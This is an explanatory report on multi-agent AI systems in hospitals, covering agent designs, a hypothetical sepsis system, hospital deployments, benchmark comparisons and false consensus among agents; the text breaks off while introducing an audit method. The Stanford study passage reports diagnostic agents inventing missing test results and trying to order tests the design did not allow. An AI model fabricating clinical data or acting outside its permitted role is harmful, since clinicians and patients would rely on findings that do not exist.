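# Risks and oversight of multi-agent AI systems in hospitals

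## What are multi-agent systems, and what do hospitals use them for?

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that use one another's outputs in their work. An agent here is software built on a large language model (such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works toward a goal over several steps and can use tools such as a records search or a scheduling system. Hospitals have used software to sort, schedule and predict for decades, but an agent uses the result of each step to determine the next, so nobody has to write out the full sequence of steps in advance.

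As of late 2026, the agents used in hospitals mostly handle administrative work, including help-desk tickets, appointments, employee questions and insurance claims. Clinical multi-agent systems exist mainly in research papers and laboratories. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies selected from 1,106 search results and found the research concentrated in benchmarks and other controlled tests.

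### From chatbot to multi-agent system

A CT scan for a patient with a chronic cough is a useful example for comparing different kinds of software. *Multi-Agent AI Systems in Healthcare* (Borkowski and Ben-Ari, 2024), a concept paper that has not been peer reviewed, outlines how agents might handle the scan from booking to follow-up.

A chatbot could explain in text why a scan makes sense, but it would not book the scan or do anything else after replying. A fixed software workflow does act, but it follows steps that a programmer set in advance, such as sending the booking form when the order comes in and then sending the reminder. It handles an alarming result the same way as a normal one unless somebody wrote a rule for it.

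A single agent starts from a goal and can take many steps toward it. For example, it can look up free imaging slots, book one, read the radiologist's report when it arrives and choose its next action based on the report. The viewpoint article *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes a single agent tasked with optimizing a patient's blood-thinning treatment, which could retrieve guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring program.

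In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task. In Borkowski and Ben-Ari's example, the system books a scan, summarizes the radiologist's reading and suggests treatments or referrals to the clinician who ordered it. Another agent then arranges later appointments and handles the patient's confirmation. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes the input of another agent or a person. Many systems also have an orchestrator, a component that assigns tasks and combines results. Yao and Yu (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Clinical Workflows* that researchers should compare whole workflows, not just the models inside them, because clinical action, evidence and accountability become visible in the handoffs.

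Most of the systems that hospitals are considering are semi-autonomous, meaning they can take some actions without approval, within limits that people set. An agent might move an appointment on its own but need a signature before ordering a drug. A person can take part in each decision ("human in the loop") or supervise the running system and intervene when necessary ("human on the loop"). *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) bases the choice between the two on how reliable the technology is and how risky the task is.

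### The trouble with "agentic AI"

Researchers define "AI agent" and "agentic AI" differently. Ranisch and Salloch use "AI agent" for a single system with a specific task and "agentic AI" for an orchestrated network of such systems. The review *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* uses the terms in much the same way. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, calls a system agentic if it plans toward a goal, keeps context, selects tools or actions, evaluates the results and adapts, and states that having several agents is not enough. Xu and colleagues have the broadest definition of these, under which a healthcare agent needs only one of four properties: looped execution in which intermediate outputs influence later operations, calls to outside tools as needed, memory of the task across steps, or coordination among roles with delegated responsibilities.

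A fixed chain of three language models, each with its own role, would therefore count as a multi-agent system under the definitions in the radiology review and in Xu and colleagues' survey, but not under the one in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

This affects any count of the evidence. The systematic review *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* draws on 58 sources, but only 12 evaluate systems with a demonstrated agentic capability. It includes chatbots and similar tools as boundary cases. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuroradiology review that screened 230 records and found nine that met its criteria. About 30% of the screened papers had used "agentic" to describe conventional deep learning.

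Even careful reviewers don't always separate multi-agent systems from other AI. In the abstract of their review, Yi and colleagues list a cut of up to 43.7% in the time radiology reports take among the benefits of multi-agent architectures. In the body of the review, that number comes from a survey of 38 studies of deep-learning triage, software that only reorders the queue of scans. The gain may well be real, but it isn't a result about agents working together.

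### Three common designs

Published clinical systems mostly follow one of three patterns. Yi and colleagues cite a systematic review by Gorenshtein and colleagues, in which 45% of clinical multi-agent studies used a sequential pipeline, 36% a supervisor and 9% voting. These percentages rest on few studies. The review covered only 20 studies of agents of any kind, and the three figures would fit five, four and one study out of eleven.

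In a sequential pipeline, each agent passes its output to the next. A Mayo Clinic group described a nine-agent pipeline for trauma radiology, including separate agents to monitor the list of incoming scans, confirm that staff ordered the right scan, detect bleeding and fractures, draft a structured preliminary report, and escalate critical results. It was a proof of concept, and the group did not test it on incoming patients. A pipeline is easy to draw and follow, but its weakness is that later agents work from whatever earlier ones pass along.

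In a supervisor design, one agent takes the orchestrator's place, breaking up the task, delegating the pieces and merging the results. MedXpert-CAD, a research system for reading chest X-rays and spinal scans, has a supervisor over a web-search agent, a chest X-ray agent and a lumbar spine agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The specialists don't need to communicate with one another, but the system depends heavily on the supervisor. If the supervisor sends a case to the wrong specialist, it doesn't matter how good that specialist is.

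In voting, several agents do the same task separately, and a rule, usually majority vote, decides the answer. Voting can also be part of other designs. *Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* describes a clear example from outside patient care, GREP-Agent, which screens scientific papers for literature reviews. A screening agent first decides whether a paper belongs in the review, and a critic agent re-evaluates that decision. If they agree, the decision stands; if not, another group of screening agents votes. People give feedback on the results, which the developers use to tune the system.

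### A worked example: seven agents for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its treatment draws on laboratory results, vital signs, imaging, drugs and intensive-care beds. Borkowski and Ben-Ari use it as their main example, describing a hypothetical system of seven specialized agents. They report no working version or test, so the design shows how such a system might fit together but not whether it would help patients.

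| Agent | What it receives | What it produces and passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and integration | Notes, orders, measurements and other patient data from many sources | Cleaned, time-stamped data in a controlled vocabulary, with short summaries of consultants' notes, for all the other agents |
| Diagnostic | The integrated data, including images, blood tests and vital signs | A signal of possible sepsis, for the risk agent |
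| Risk stratification | The possible sepsis case and the patient's data | Standard severity scores and a forecast for the next 24 to 48 hours, for the treatment agent |
| Treatment recommendation | The risk assessment, clinical guidelines and records of similar patients | A suggested plan of antibiotics, fluids and, if needed, drugs that raise blood pressure, for the clinician |
| Resource management | The severity of all current cases and the availability of resources | Priorities for allocating those resources |
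| Monitoring and alert | Real-time data on the response to treatment | Alerts to the care team when the patient worsens or fails to improve |
| Documentation and reporting | Actions, responses and outcomes | Updates to the electronic health record (the hospital's digital file on each patient) and summaries for the next shift |

The first four agents form a pipeline. The other three run alongside it, and the paper names no orchestrator. It adds a quality-control agent that monitors the outputs of all the others, and another that adjusts confidence scores against observed outcomes, so the "seven-agent" system has nine agents in total. Each agent would have its own language model, but much of the calculating would use older methods, such as queueing theory for patient flow and statistical forecasting for vital signs.

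The design involves people at several points. Clinicians see the treatment agent's suggestions as order items they can edit, next to references and excerpts from the literature. If the agent's confidence is too low or it can't compute a clear course of treatment, it stops and a person takes over. If agents disagree by more than a set threshold, the case goes automatically to human review, though the design doesn't specify a value for the threshold. Writing to the health record requires approval at several levels, with stricter conditions for more critical information.

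The early handoffs have fewer checks. Unless a low confidence score or a disagreement triggers a review, nobody has to look at the data agent's summary before the diagnostic agent uses it, or at the diagnostic signal before the risk agent computes its scores. A doctor who reads the final plan sees it after three other agents have shaped it. Staff could step in earlier by comparing a summary with the original note or by rejecting a suspected case before scoring. The risk agent's display of the main risk factors would help with that. But a hospital would have to choose to add these checks and find people with time to do them.

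### What it means for agents to adapt

Agents are often described as "adaptive", a word that covers several ordinary mechanisms. One is replanning, in which the agent takes a step and uses the result to choose the next one. Yi and colleagues call this basic cycle plan, action, observation. In the Mayo Clinic group's trauma example, an agent detects bleeding inside the skull. A single-purpose detector would stop there, but this finding leads the agent to pull the patient's clotting tests. The tests show that the blood clots too slowly, and the draft report then includes both findings and a recommendation to involve neurosurgery.

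A language model by itself retains nothing between requests, so developers also give agents a memory of earlier steps and results, which may last for a single task or for much longer. Without this memory, a monitoring agent could report that a patient's blood pressure is low, but not that it is still low two hours after the patient received fluids.

Agents also respond to other agents. In GREP-Agent, the voting group runs only if the critic disagrees with the first screener. In the sepsis design, every output carries a confidence score, and later agents give less weight to inputs with low scores. Together, these mechanisms might lead the monitoring agent to raise an alert when a septic patient isn't recovering, the risk agent to recompute its scores from the new readings, and the treatment agent to suggest a drug to raise blood pressure where it had earlier suggested only fluids.

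In all of these cases, the underlying models stay the same and only the information they receive changes. Borkowski and Ben-Ari propose going further, by shifting influence over time toward the agents that have performed best and periodically retraining the models on data from several institutions. A hospital that approved such a system would be running a somewhat different one months later, so it would be agreeing to much more than if it approved an agent that rereads a chart.

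### What hospitals run today

Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, described its routine use of agents to Becker's Hospital Review. One agent sorts every incoming IT ticket. It triaged more than 150,000 tickets in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours, or about eight minutes a ticket if both numbers cover the same period. A human-resources service resolved about 35,000 employee questions without anyone opening a case, which Intermountain equates to the work of about 40 full-time positions. Another agent adjusts job advertisements based on their performance, and recruitment marketing fell by more than 25%. AI agents in the call center cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments.

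Intermountain also has a financial tool that uses agents to compare clinical documentation with each insurer's requirements. The health system credits it with a 50% improvement in "post-claims denial outcomes", a phrase that could mean fewer denials or more successful appeals. Intermountain reported all of these numbers itself, without a comparison group.

The ticket sorter and the job-advertisement tool are single agents as Becker's describes them. The financial tool involves several agents, but nothing in the description shows that any of them uses another's output. Agents that each check a separate document are closer to a group of independent tools than to a multi-agent system. The description of the call center is ambiguous in the same way.

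Other deployments get similar coverage but are less like multi-agent systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* describes two examples. Banner Health gave more than 55,000 employees a private chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude. Hackensack Meridian Health launched separate agents on Google's Gemini, each with its own job. One finds best practices and internal policies for nurses in neonatal intensive care, and another analyzes trends in laboratory values and generates preventive-care recommendations.

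Hospitals are more careful with clinical work. Eric Shelley, vice president of information services at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told Becker's that for high-stakes clinical workflows "we're still in the first inning". Northwestern's early successes with agents have been in administration, documentation support and coding, where it can tolerate some error. The caution is more about AI acting independently than about using AI in medicine. Since 2024 Northwestern has used generative AI to draft radiology reports, according to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*. The chief of emergency radiology, Samir Abboud, checks each draft, and no agent passes work to another. A report that took him as little as 75 seconds now takes about 45.

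Jane Moran, chief information and digital officer of Mass General Brigham, told Becker's that her organization had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents because governance, security and monitoring had to come first. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agentic AI with patients, for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but only in the departments that tried it. Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, reported that as of October 2026 technology chiefs, including those of Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, still refused to deploy AI for some uses.

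Surveys suggest faster adoption, but most come from companies with something to sell. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on a poll of 250 health security and AI strategy officials in which 28% of organizations had agentic AI in production and another 44% were piloting or testing it. Some 88% expected agents to work with at least some autonomy on clinical and administrative tasks, and 72% reported AI tools or agents going live without formal IT approval. The digital security company Imprivata commissioned the poll, and it has an interest in hospitals believing that agents are arriving quickly and need guarding. Deloitte, which advises health systems on such projects, found that 61% of respondents were already building agentic AI or had a budget for it. This is a looser measure of adoption because it includes respondents who had a budget but had not started building.

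Two further surveys cover how much independence hospitals want AI to have. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 12.5% of health system leaders said fully autonomous AI had been the most valuable kind so far, while 75% relied on people to validate outputs. Every percentage in the article is a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests that very few people answered. In a survey covered by HIT Consultant (2026), hospital technology executives wanted clinicians to control AI and did not want it to replace clinicians' judgment. Carta Healthcare, which released that survey, sells a service that pairs AI with human clinical reviewers.

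None of these percentages measures the use of multi-agent systems in patient care. A hospital with one ticket-sorting agent could truthfully answer that it has agentic AI in production. In a review cited by Yi and colleagues, Collaco and colleagues searched all of healthcare for studies of agents and found seven that qualified. Multi-agent designs were the most common type, and only one of the seven studies involved deployment with real patients.

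## Do several agents perform better than one?

Whether several agents perform better than one depends mostly on the type of work. Dividing the work among agents helps a great deal when many small, unrelated tasks arrive at once. In diagnosis, a team of agents usually scores about as well as a good single model or a few points better, and it often costs much more to run. Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks that use stored patient records, published cases or exam questions, so it measures the software's answers rather than patient outcomes.

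### Many small tasks at once

One argument for dividing work among several agents is that a language model's accuracy tends to fall as unrelated material fills its context. The context is the instructions, documents and earlier steps the model currently has to work with, and the model processes all of it each time it produces output.

In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with several at Mount Sinai in New York. They mixed three kinds of task: finding abstracts of cancer papers, pulling specific fields out of discharge notes, and calculating drug doses. Each batch held 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and could use all the tools. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker agent with only one tool, then merged the answers.

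With five tasks, the multi-agent system got 90.6% of the answers right and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, the multi-agent system fell to 65.3% and the single agent to 16.6%. These results pool four models. The strongest, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 96% under both arrangements with five tasks, so dividing the work did not improve its accuracy. With 80 tasks, it scored 91.4% in the multi-agent system but only 33.9% alone.

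The cost also depended on the load. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. For 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini used about 60,000 tokens as a team and 3.9 million alone. The team took three times as long as the single agent on five tasks, but the single agent took almost three times as long as the team on 80. (The published times are in seconds, which would mean nearly three hours for five short tasks. The unit may be a misprint, but the ratios would be the same.)

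Klang and colleagues think the team keeps performing well because each worker receives only the text for its own task and the orchestrator collects the answers without lengthening any worker's prompt. This is plausible, but it is more an argument for short, separate contexts than for teamwork. The workers never used one another's answers, so they could not pass on mistakes. A simple program that opened a new session for each task would also keep the contexts short, but the study did not test one. Failed runs also complicate the comparison, because many of the large single-agent batches on the two weakest models stopped early and returned nothing usable.

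Every task had one correct answer, which a program could check by matching text. None required clinical judgement, such as deciding whether a patient's symptoms justify a scan. A hospital could take the result as a good reason to divide a queue of routine lookups and calculations among several agents, but it is weak evidence about how they would perform at diagnosis.

### The Optimization Paradox

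In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested diagnosis using the records of 2,400 real patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon wall).

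The team split diagnosis into three tasks: requesting examinations, blood tests and scans; labelling each laboratory value as high, normal or low; and ranking the possible diagnoses. In their example, a 27-year-old man has pain that has moved to the lower right of his abdomen. The system requests a blood count and a marker of inflammation, labels the results high, requests a CT scan, receives a report of a swollen appendix and ranks appendicitis first. A single-agent system does all three tasks with one model. The multi-agent systems gave each task to a separate agent, in a fixed order.

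Bedi and colleagues used 20 cases to develop the prompts, 1,190 to choose components and another 1,190 for the final test. They first ran eight models on all three tasks and picked the best at each. GPT-4o was best at gathering information, measured as the share of guideline-recommended kinds of test that a model requested, divided by the number of tests it ordered per patient. GPT-4.1 was best at labelling laboratory values, with 85.4% correct, and Gemini-2.0-Flash was best at diagnosis, with 78%. They combined these three models into a "Best of Breed" system and compared it with 25 other multi-agent systems and 8 single-agent ones.

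| System | Gathers information | Labels laboratory values | Diagnoses | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Breed | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 67.7% |
| Top multi-agent system | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| Best single agent | One model | Same model | Same model | 75.6% |

The system built from the best parts scored almost ten points lower than the top multi-agent system and eight points lower than the best single agent. The top system used two of the same models, but with their roles swapped.

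The errors help explain why. GPT-4o had won on a score that rewarded ordering few tests, and in 84 of the 1,190 cases it stopped before it had essential information, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. Gemini then had to diagnose from what it received. It tried to order tests in 165 cases, which the design did not allow, and invented test results in the same number of cases. The top system invented results in five cases.

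Missing information can't fully explain the invented results, because Best of Breed invented results in about twice as many cases as the team counted as short of information. Bedi and colleagues suspect that models from different developers format and phrase things differently, so some information gets lost or misread when it passes between them. Their evidence for this is weaker. After the team excluded a one-model system that scored only 54%, median accuracy was 71.2% for systems with three different models and 74.3% for systems with one model throughout. The difference was not statistically significant once they corrected for multiple comparisons.

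Good process scores did not predict correct diagnoses because they measured whether each agent followed the procedure for its own task, not whether the next agent could use the result. Across all the systems, the information-gathering score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). An agent can also label a laboratory value as high without knowing what it means for the patient. The four best models at this labelling task scored within 1.5 points of one another, so choosing the best one gained very little.

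As a group, the multi-agent systems had better process scores than the single agents. If you pair every multi-agent system with every single-agent one, the multi-agent system scores better in 78.4% of the comparisons on gathering information and 87.5% on interpreting it. It also has the lower computing cost in 76.9% of them, so using several agents isn't always more expensive. On diagnostic accuracy, it scores better in 52.9%, which is not statistically significant.

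The ten-point gap may slightly overstate the top system's advantage, because the team chose it as the best of many on the same cases they used for the comparison. But Best of Breed outperformed only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems and one of the eight single agents, so its poor result doesn't depend on that choice. A bigger limitation is that all the patients came from one hospital and had one of four diseases. The agents also worked in a fixed sequence, and a design that let the diagnosing agent send back a request for a scan might have avoided some of these failures.

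### Accuracy against cost

Other benchmarks mostly find modest gains that require a lot of extra resources. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenManus, an open-source agent system that can search the web and run code, with its underlying model, Llama-4. The tests were 214 simulated interviews, in which the software questions an AI patient before giving a diagnosis, and 862 difficult multiple-choice questions. *ConfAgents* (2025) compares GPT-4o alone with two published designs for multi-agent consultation, on questions from the MedQA medical exam dataset.

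| Test | Single model | Agent system | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated interviews (Liu and colleagues) | 51.4% | 48.1% to 60.3%, depending on the version | 6 to 12 times the tokens, up to about twice the time |
| Multiple-choice questions (Liu and colleagues) | 23.2% | 30.3% | About 100 times the tokens, 20 seconds instead of 0.08 |
| Exam questions (*ConfAgents*) | 48.6% | 58.8% and 60.8% | Up to nearly 50 times the time |

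In the interviews, OpenManus did slightly worse than Llama-4 until Liu and colleagues added medical instructions, and even the best version's gain was not statistically significant. The gain on the multiple-choice questions was significant, but GPT-4.1 alone reached 28.8% with about a hundredth of the tokens. A hospital might get most of that improvement much more cheaply by switching to a better model.

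The ConfAgents gains are larger, but the single-model score is surprisingly low. Liu and colleagues cite a score of 86.1% for the older GPT-4 on the US medical licensing exam, and MedQA consists of similar board-exam questions. The ConfAgents test may have used a harder selection of questions. If the setup instead lowered the single model's score, the comparison would overstate the advantage of teams.

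Tools can also account for gains that seem to come from teamwork. *MDIA* (2026) cites a systematic review of 20 clinical studies in which single agents with tools outperformed language models alone by a median of 53 percentage points. OpenManus adds tools, extra steps and several layers of agent software at once, so its results can't show how much the layers contribute.

Teams may also perform better simply because they do more computing. A single model can use extra computing too, for example by answering a question several times and taking the most common answer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning tokens for non-medical questions that require combining several facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families and five team designs, unless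 the researchers made it hard enough for the models to use their context. Tran and Kiela base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that a summary of a patient's record can't contain more information about the patient than the record itself, so an agent that reads only the summary can at best match one that reads the full record.

Medical studies rarely make this comparison fairly. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, found that studies of AI for reading tissue slides differ in models, training data and computing budgets, so it is hard to tell whether any gain comes from how the agents are organized. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) reports that teams of agents running GPT-4.1 on ten general benchmarks showed gains on some tasks and losses on others.

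The extra cost and delay can be small in absolute terms. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), the multi-agent version of an assistant that explains check-up results cost 1.9 cents per question instead of just under one cent, and took 19 seconds instead of 15. These differences hardly matter to somebody reading results at home. The multi-agent version's answers were 34% longer, which may have helped its quality scores.

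### When specialists help

Some studies find a benefit from giving agents separate clinical roles, but it depends on the information the agents receive about those roles. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built seven specialist agents, each checking for one "red flag" that a headache may have a dangerous cause. They tested the system on 90 published cases with five language models and compared it with the same models working alone. Some agents received only a question, such as whether the patient had a thunderclap headache. Others also received a definition and a list of signs drawn from clinical guidelines.

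The researchers used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported red flags that were real with the share of real ones the system found. The best team, which had the guideline definitions, scored 0.605, while the same model alone, with only the question, scored 0.542. Without the definitions, the team scored lower than the single model for four of the five models. For one of them, the score fell from 0.557 alone to 0.376 as a team. Assigning an agent a specialty, such as papilledema, apparently helps little unless the agent is also told what to look for.

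Even the best result came from fewer false alarms. On average, the team found 79.6% of a patient's red flags and the single model found 80.6%, a weakness in a system meant to catch dangerous headaches. Wu, Zhang and colleagues consider the system's overall accuracy too low for clinical use.

Results for treatment planning are mixed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, found that a single agent in the role of a general practitioner did as well as a simulated team of specialists for patients with several conditions, but they tested only four cases. In an early version of the team, every specialist proposed drugs from the start, and the merged plan often contained unnecessary ones. The researchers then had the general practitioner call in specialists only for a specific conflict, such as a drug for one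 condition that worsens another.

By contrast, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that a team of agents for stroke treatment made substantially fewer errors than the models alone. The team still invented content in 20.6% of its outputs, compared with 33.6% for the models alone, and left out important content in 24.5%, compared with 38.5%. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also reports consistent gains over strong single-agent methods, including on patient data related to the Stanford team's.

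*MedAgentBoard* (2025) compared teams of agents with single models and older specialized methods on a wider range of tasks. Teams completed more of the required steps in clinical workflow automation, but they did not consistently beat advanced single models at answering medical questions. Older specialized methods generally did better than either at predicting outcomes from health records and answering questions about medical images.

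### Results with newer models

The Mount Sinai and Stanford studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study with 2026 models. Newer models might handle long contexts better, which would shrink the advantage Mount Sinai found for dividing the work. They might also be less likely to invent a missing test result.

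A few recent studies offer partial evidence. *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, on 302 cases. A single agent diagnosed 48.5% correctly, a collaborative team 49.8% and a hierarchical team 50.0%, or about five more cases than the single agent. An adversarial team, in which agents challenged one another, got 27.3% right because the challenges led it to abandon correct diagnoses.

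MDIA, a multi-agent diagnostic pipeline, scored 0.627 on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that scores answers to clinical questions, while GPT-5.4 as a single agent scored 0.481. But GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, and other AI graders gave different results, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 190 difficult published cases. Each model wrote separate opinions in up to five specialist roles, then combined them and revised the result over up to five rounds. The final reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria applied to both, including factual accuracy and coherent reasoning. The scores came from an AI judge that the researchers had calibrated against physicians' ratings. This is encouraging for combined opinions, but the final reports also took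 far more computation. The researchers warn that such a gain does not show that discussion between agents caused it.

### How errors add up

A chain of reliable agents can still be unreliable. Suppose seven agents work in sequence, each gets its step right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error makes the final result wrong. The chance that all seven steps are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so about three results in ten would be wrong.

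If a check after each step corrects half of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that all seven steps are correct rises to 0.975⁷, or about 84%. In general, for n steps with an error rate of e per step and checks that correct a share c of the errors, the chance is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. To make the whole chain 95% reliable, the checks would have to correct about 85% of the errors at every step.

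The number of steps that follow one another matters, not the total number of agents. In the seven-agent sepsis design, for example, only four agents form a chain, which would give about 81%.

The same multiplication applies to a single agent that takes seven steps, so the calculation isn't an argument against teams. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a way to compare the two. A single agent becomes less accurate as its context fills up, while a team can lose information at each handoff. Splitting the work improves accuracy if using fresh agents prevents more errors over the whole run than the handoffs add. In a non-medical test of ledger reconciliation, the paper's model correctly predicted that a chain of agents taking five steps each would beat a single agent at every length tested.

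A small change in the error rate at handoffs can change the answer, as a made-up example of a seven-step task shows. If a single agent has a 95% chance of getting the first step right and that chance falls by one percentage point with each later step, it completes all seven steps correctly 56% of the time. If a different agent does each step with 95% accuracy, and each of the six handoffs has a 1% chance of losing something essential, the team succeeds 66% of the time. If the chance of a loss at each handoff is 4%, the team succeeds 55% of the time, slightly less often than the single agent.

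These calculations leave out a lot. Errors are often not independent, especially if the same model runs every agent. If mistakes cluster in the same difficult cases, more than 70% of results will be free of errors, but a second agent will also be less likely to notice the first one's mistakes. Some steps may also never happen. In the headache system, the orchestrator sometimes failed to call a needed specialist agent, so the researchers added ordinary code to find and run the missing agents.

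Many errors also do no harm. A wrong label on a minor blood test, for example, often won't change a diagnosis of appendicitis. The best models in the Stanford study labelled about 85% of laboratory values correctly. If each patient had just ten values and errors were independent, only about 20% of patients would have every value labelled correctly, yet the better systems diagnosed about three-quarters of patients correctly.

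The calculation's most important omission is mismatch between agents. It treats 95% as a fixed property of an agent, but an agent's reliability depends on what it receives. Gemini-2.0-Flash diagnosed 78% of the development cases correctly when it gathered its own information. As the diagnosing agent in Best of Breed, working from what two other models gave it, it diagnosed 67.7% of the test cases correctly. A hospital that buys agents from several vendors can't work out the combined system's reliability from each vendor's score. It has to run the whole chain on real cases and check the final diagnoses, as Bedi and colleagues recommend before any such system goes into use.

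## How much does agreement between agents prove?

Agreement between agents is strong evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. If three agents examine a patient's record separately and reach the same diagnosis, the diagnosis is wrong only if all three made a mistake, but if two of them adopt the first one's answer, one mistake is enough to make all three wrong. Tests on medical questions suggest that panels of agents often produce false consensus, which is agreement that does not come from independent checking of the evidence.

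A panel of simulated specialists is reassuring because it resembles a meeting of hospital specialists about a difficult case. A radiologist, a pathologist and a surgeon who agree about a tumor have trained differently and have often examined different evidence, such as the scan, the tissue sample and the patient. In a simulated panel, the "radiologist" and the "pathologist" may be the same language model with different instructions, reading the same case description. They may also see each other's answers before giving their own. Human specialists also influence one another and sometimes settle on a diagnosis too early, but copies of one model have far more in common than they do.

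### A panel of three agents

Suppose three agents each decide whether a patient has appendicitis, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Out of 1,000 patients, the agents would agree on 520 and be correct on 512 of those, so a unanimous answer would be correct about 98% of the time.

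Now suppose that for 70% of patients the agents share one judgement, perhaps because they all rely on the same summary of the record. That judgement is still right 80% of the time, so each agent is as accurate as before. But for these 700 patients the agents always agree, whether they are right or wrong.

| Patients | All three right | All three wrong | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
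| 1,000 with independent judgements | 512 | 8 | 98.5% |
| 700 with a shared judgement | 560 | 140 | 80% |
| 300 with independent judgements | 154 | 2 | 98.5% |
| The 700 and the 300 together | 714 | 142 | 83.4% |

With this much overlap, a unanimous answer from three agents is only slightly better than one agent's opinion. Smaller overlaps also make agreement less reliable. A unanimous answer is right about 95% of the time if the agents share a judgement for 10% of patients, and about 90% of the time if they share one for 30%.

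The overlap can also make the panel look better than it is if a hospital judges it by how rarely it needs a doctor. Some designs, including the sepsis system described earlier, send a case to a person when the agents disagree. Under this rule, if the agents were independent, a doctor would review 480 of the 1,000 patients, and 8 wrong diagnoses would get through without review. With the overlap, the doctor would review only 144 patients, but 142 wrong diagnoses would get through.

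Most cases have more than two possible diagnoses, which should make agreement between agents more convincing, but only if their wrong answers are spread across different diagnoses. If ten diagnoses are possible, agents that make errors independently will seldom pick the same wrong one.

### Shared mistakes

Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a typical pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, so buying agents from two vendors instead of one may not make their errors much more independent.

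*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a similar pattern for 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions, including 160 that every model got wrong. Each of these 160 questions had ten options, so if the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

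Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because very different models can choose the same wrong option when it is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with a baseline for how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. This correction helps in choosing models that differ from one another. It matters less to a doctor reading a unanimous answer, because a shared error is just as wrong whether it comes from similar models or a misleading case.

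Asking one model the same question many times is the closest comparison to a panel of copies. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected in sets of 50 attempts at each question. On a group of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts in 77% of the sets. Its most common answer was right in 52% of these highly consistent sets, compared with 48% of all sets, so the consistency of an answer added very little information about whether it was right.

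Agreement was more useful in other tests. When the smaller GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its highly consistent answers were wrong. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was positive but weak to moderate (0.20 to 0.59). Ding used science and mathematics questions and models that are no longer current, so these percentages don't apply to diagnosis.

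### How MedAgentAudit worked

The most detailed medical evidence comes from MedAgentAudit, a method for examining each step of a discussion between agents as well as the final answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used it on six published systems:

- **MedAgents** recruits specialists for each case. A coordinating agent merges their views into a report, which the specialists review until they agree or reach a limit on rounds.
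- **ColaCare** works similarly, but with roles set in advance.
- **MAC** has general medical experts debate under a supervisor.
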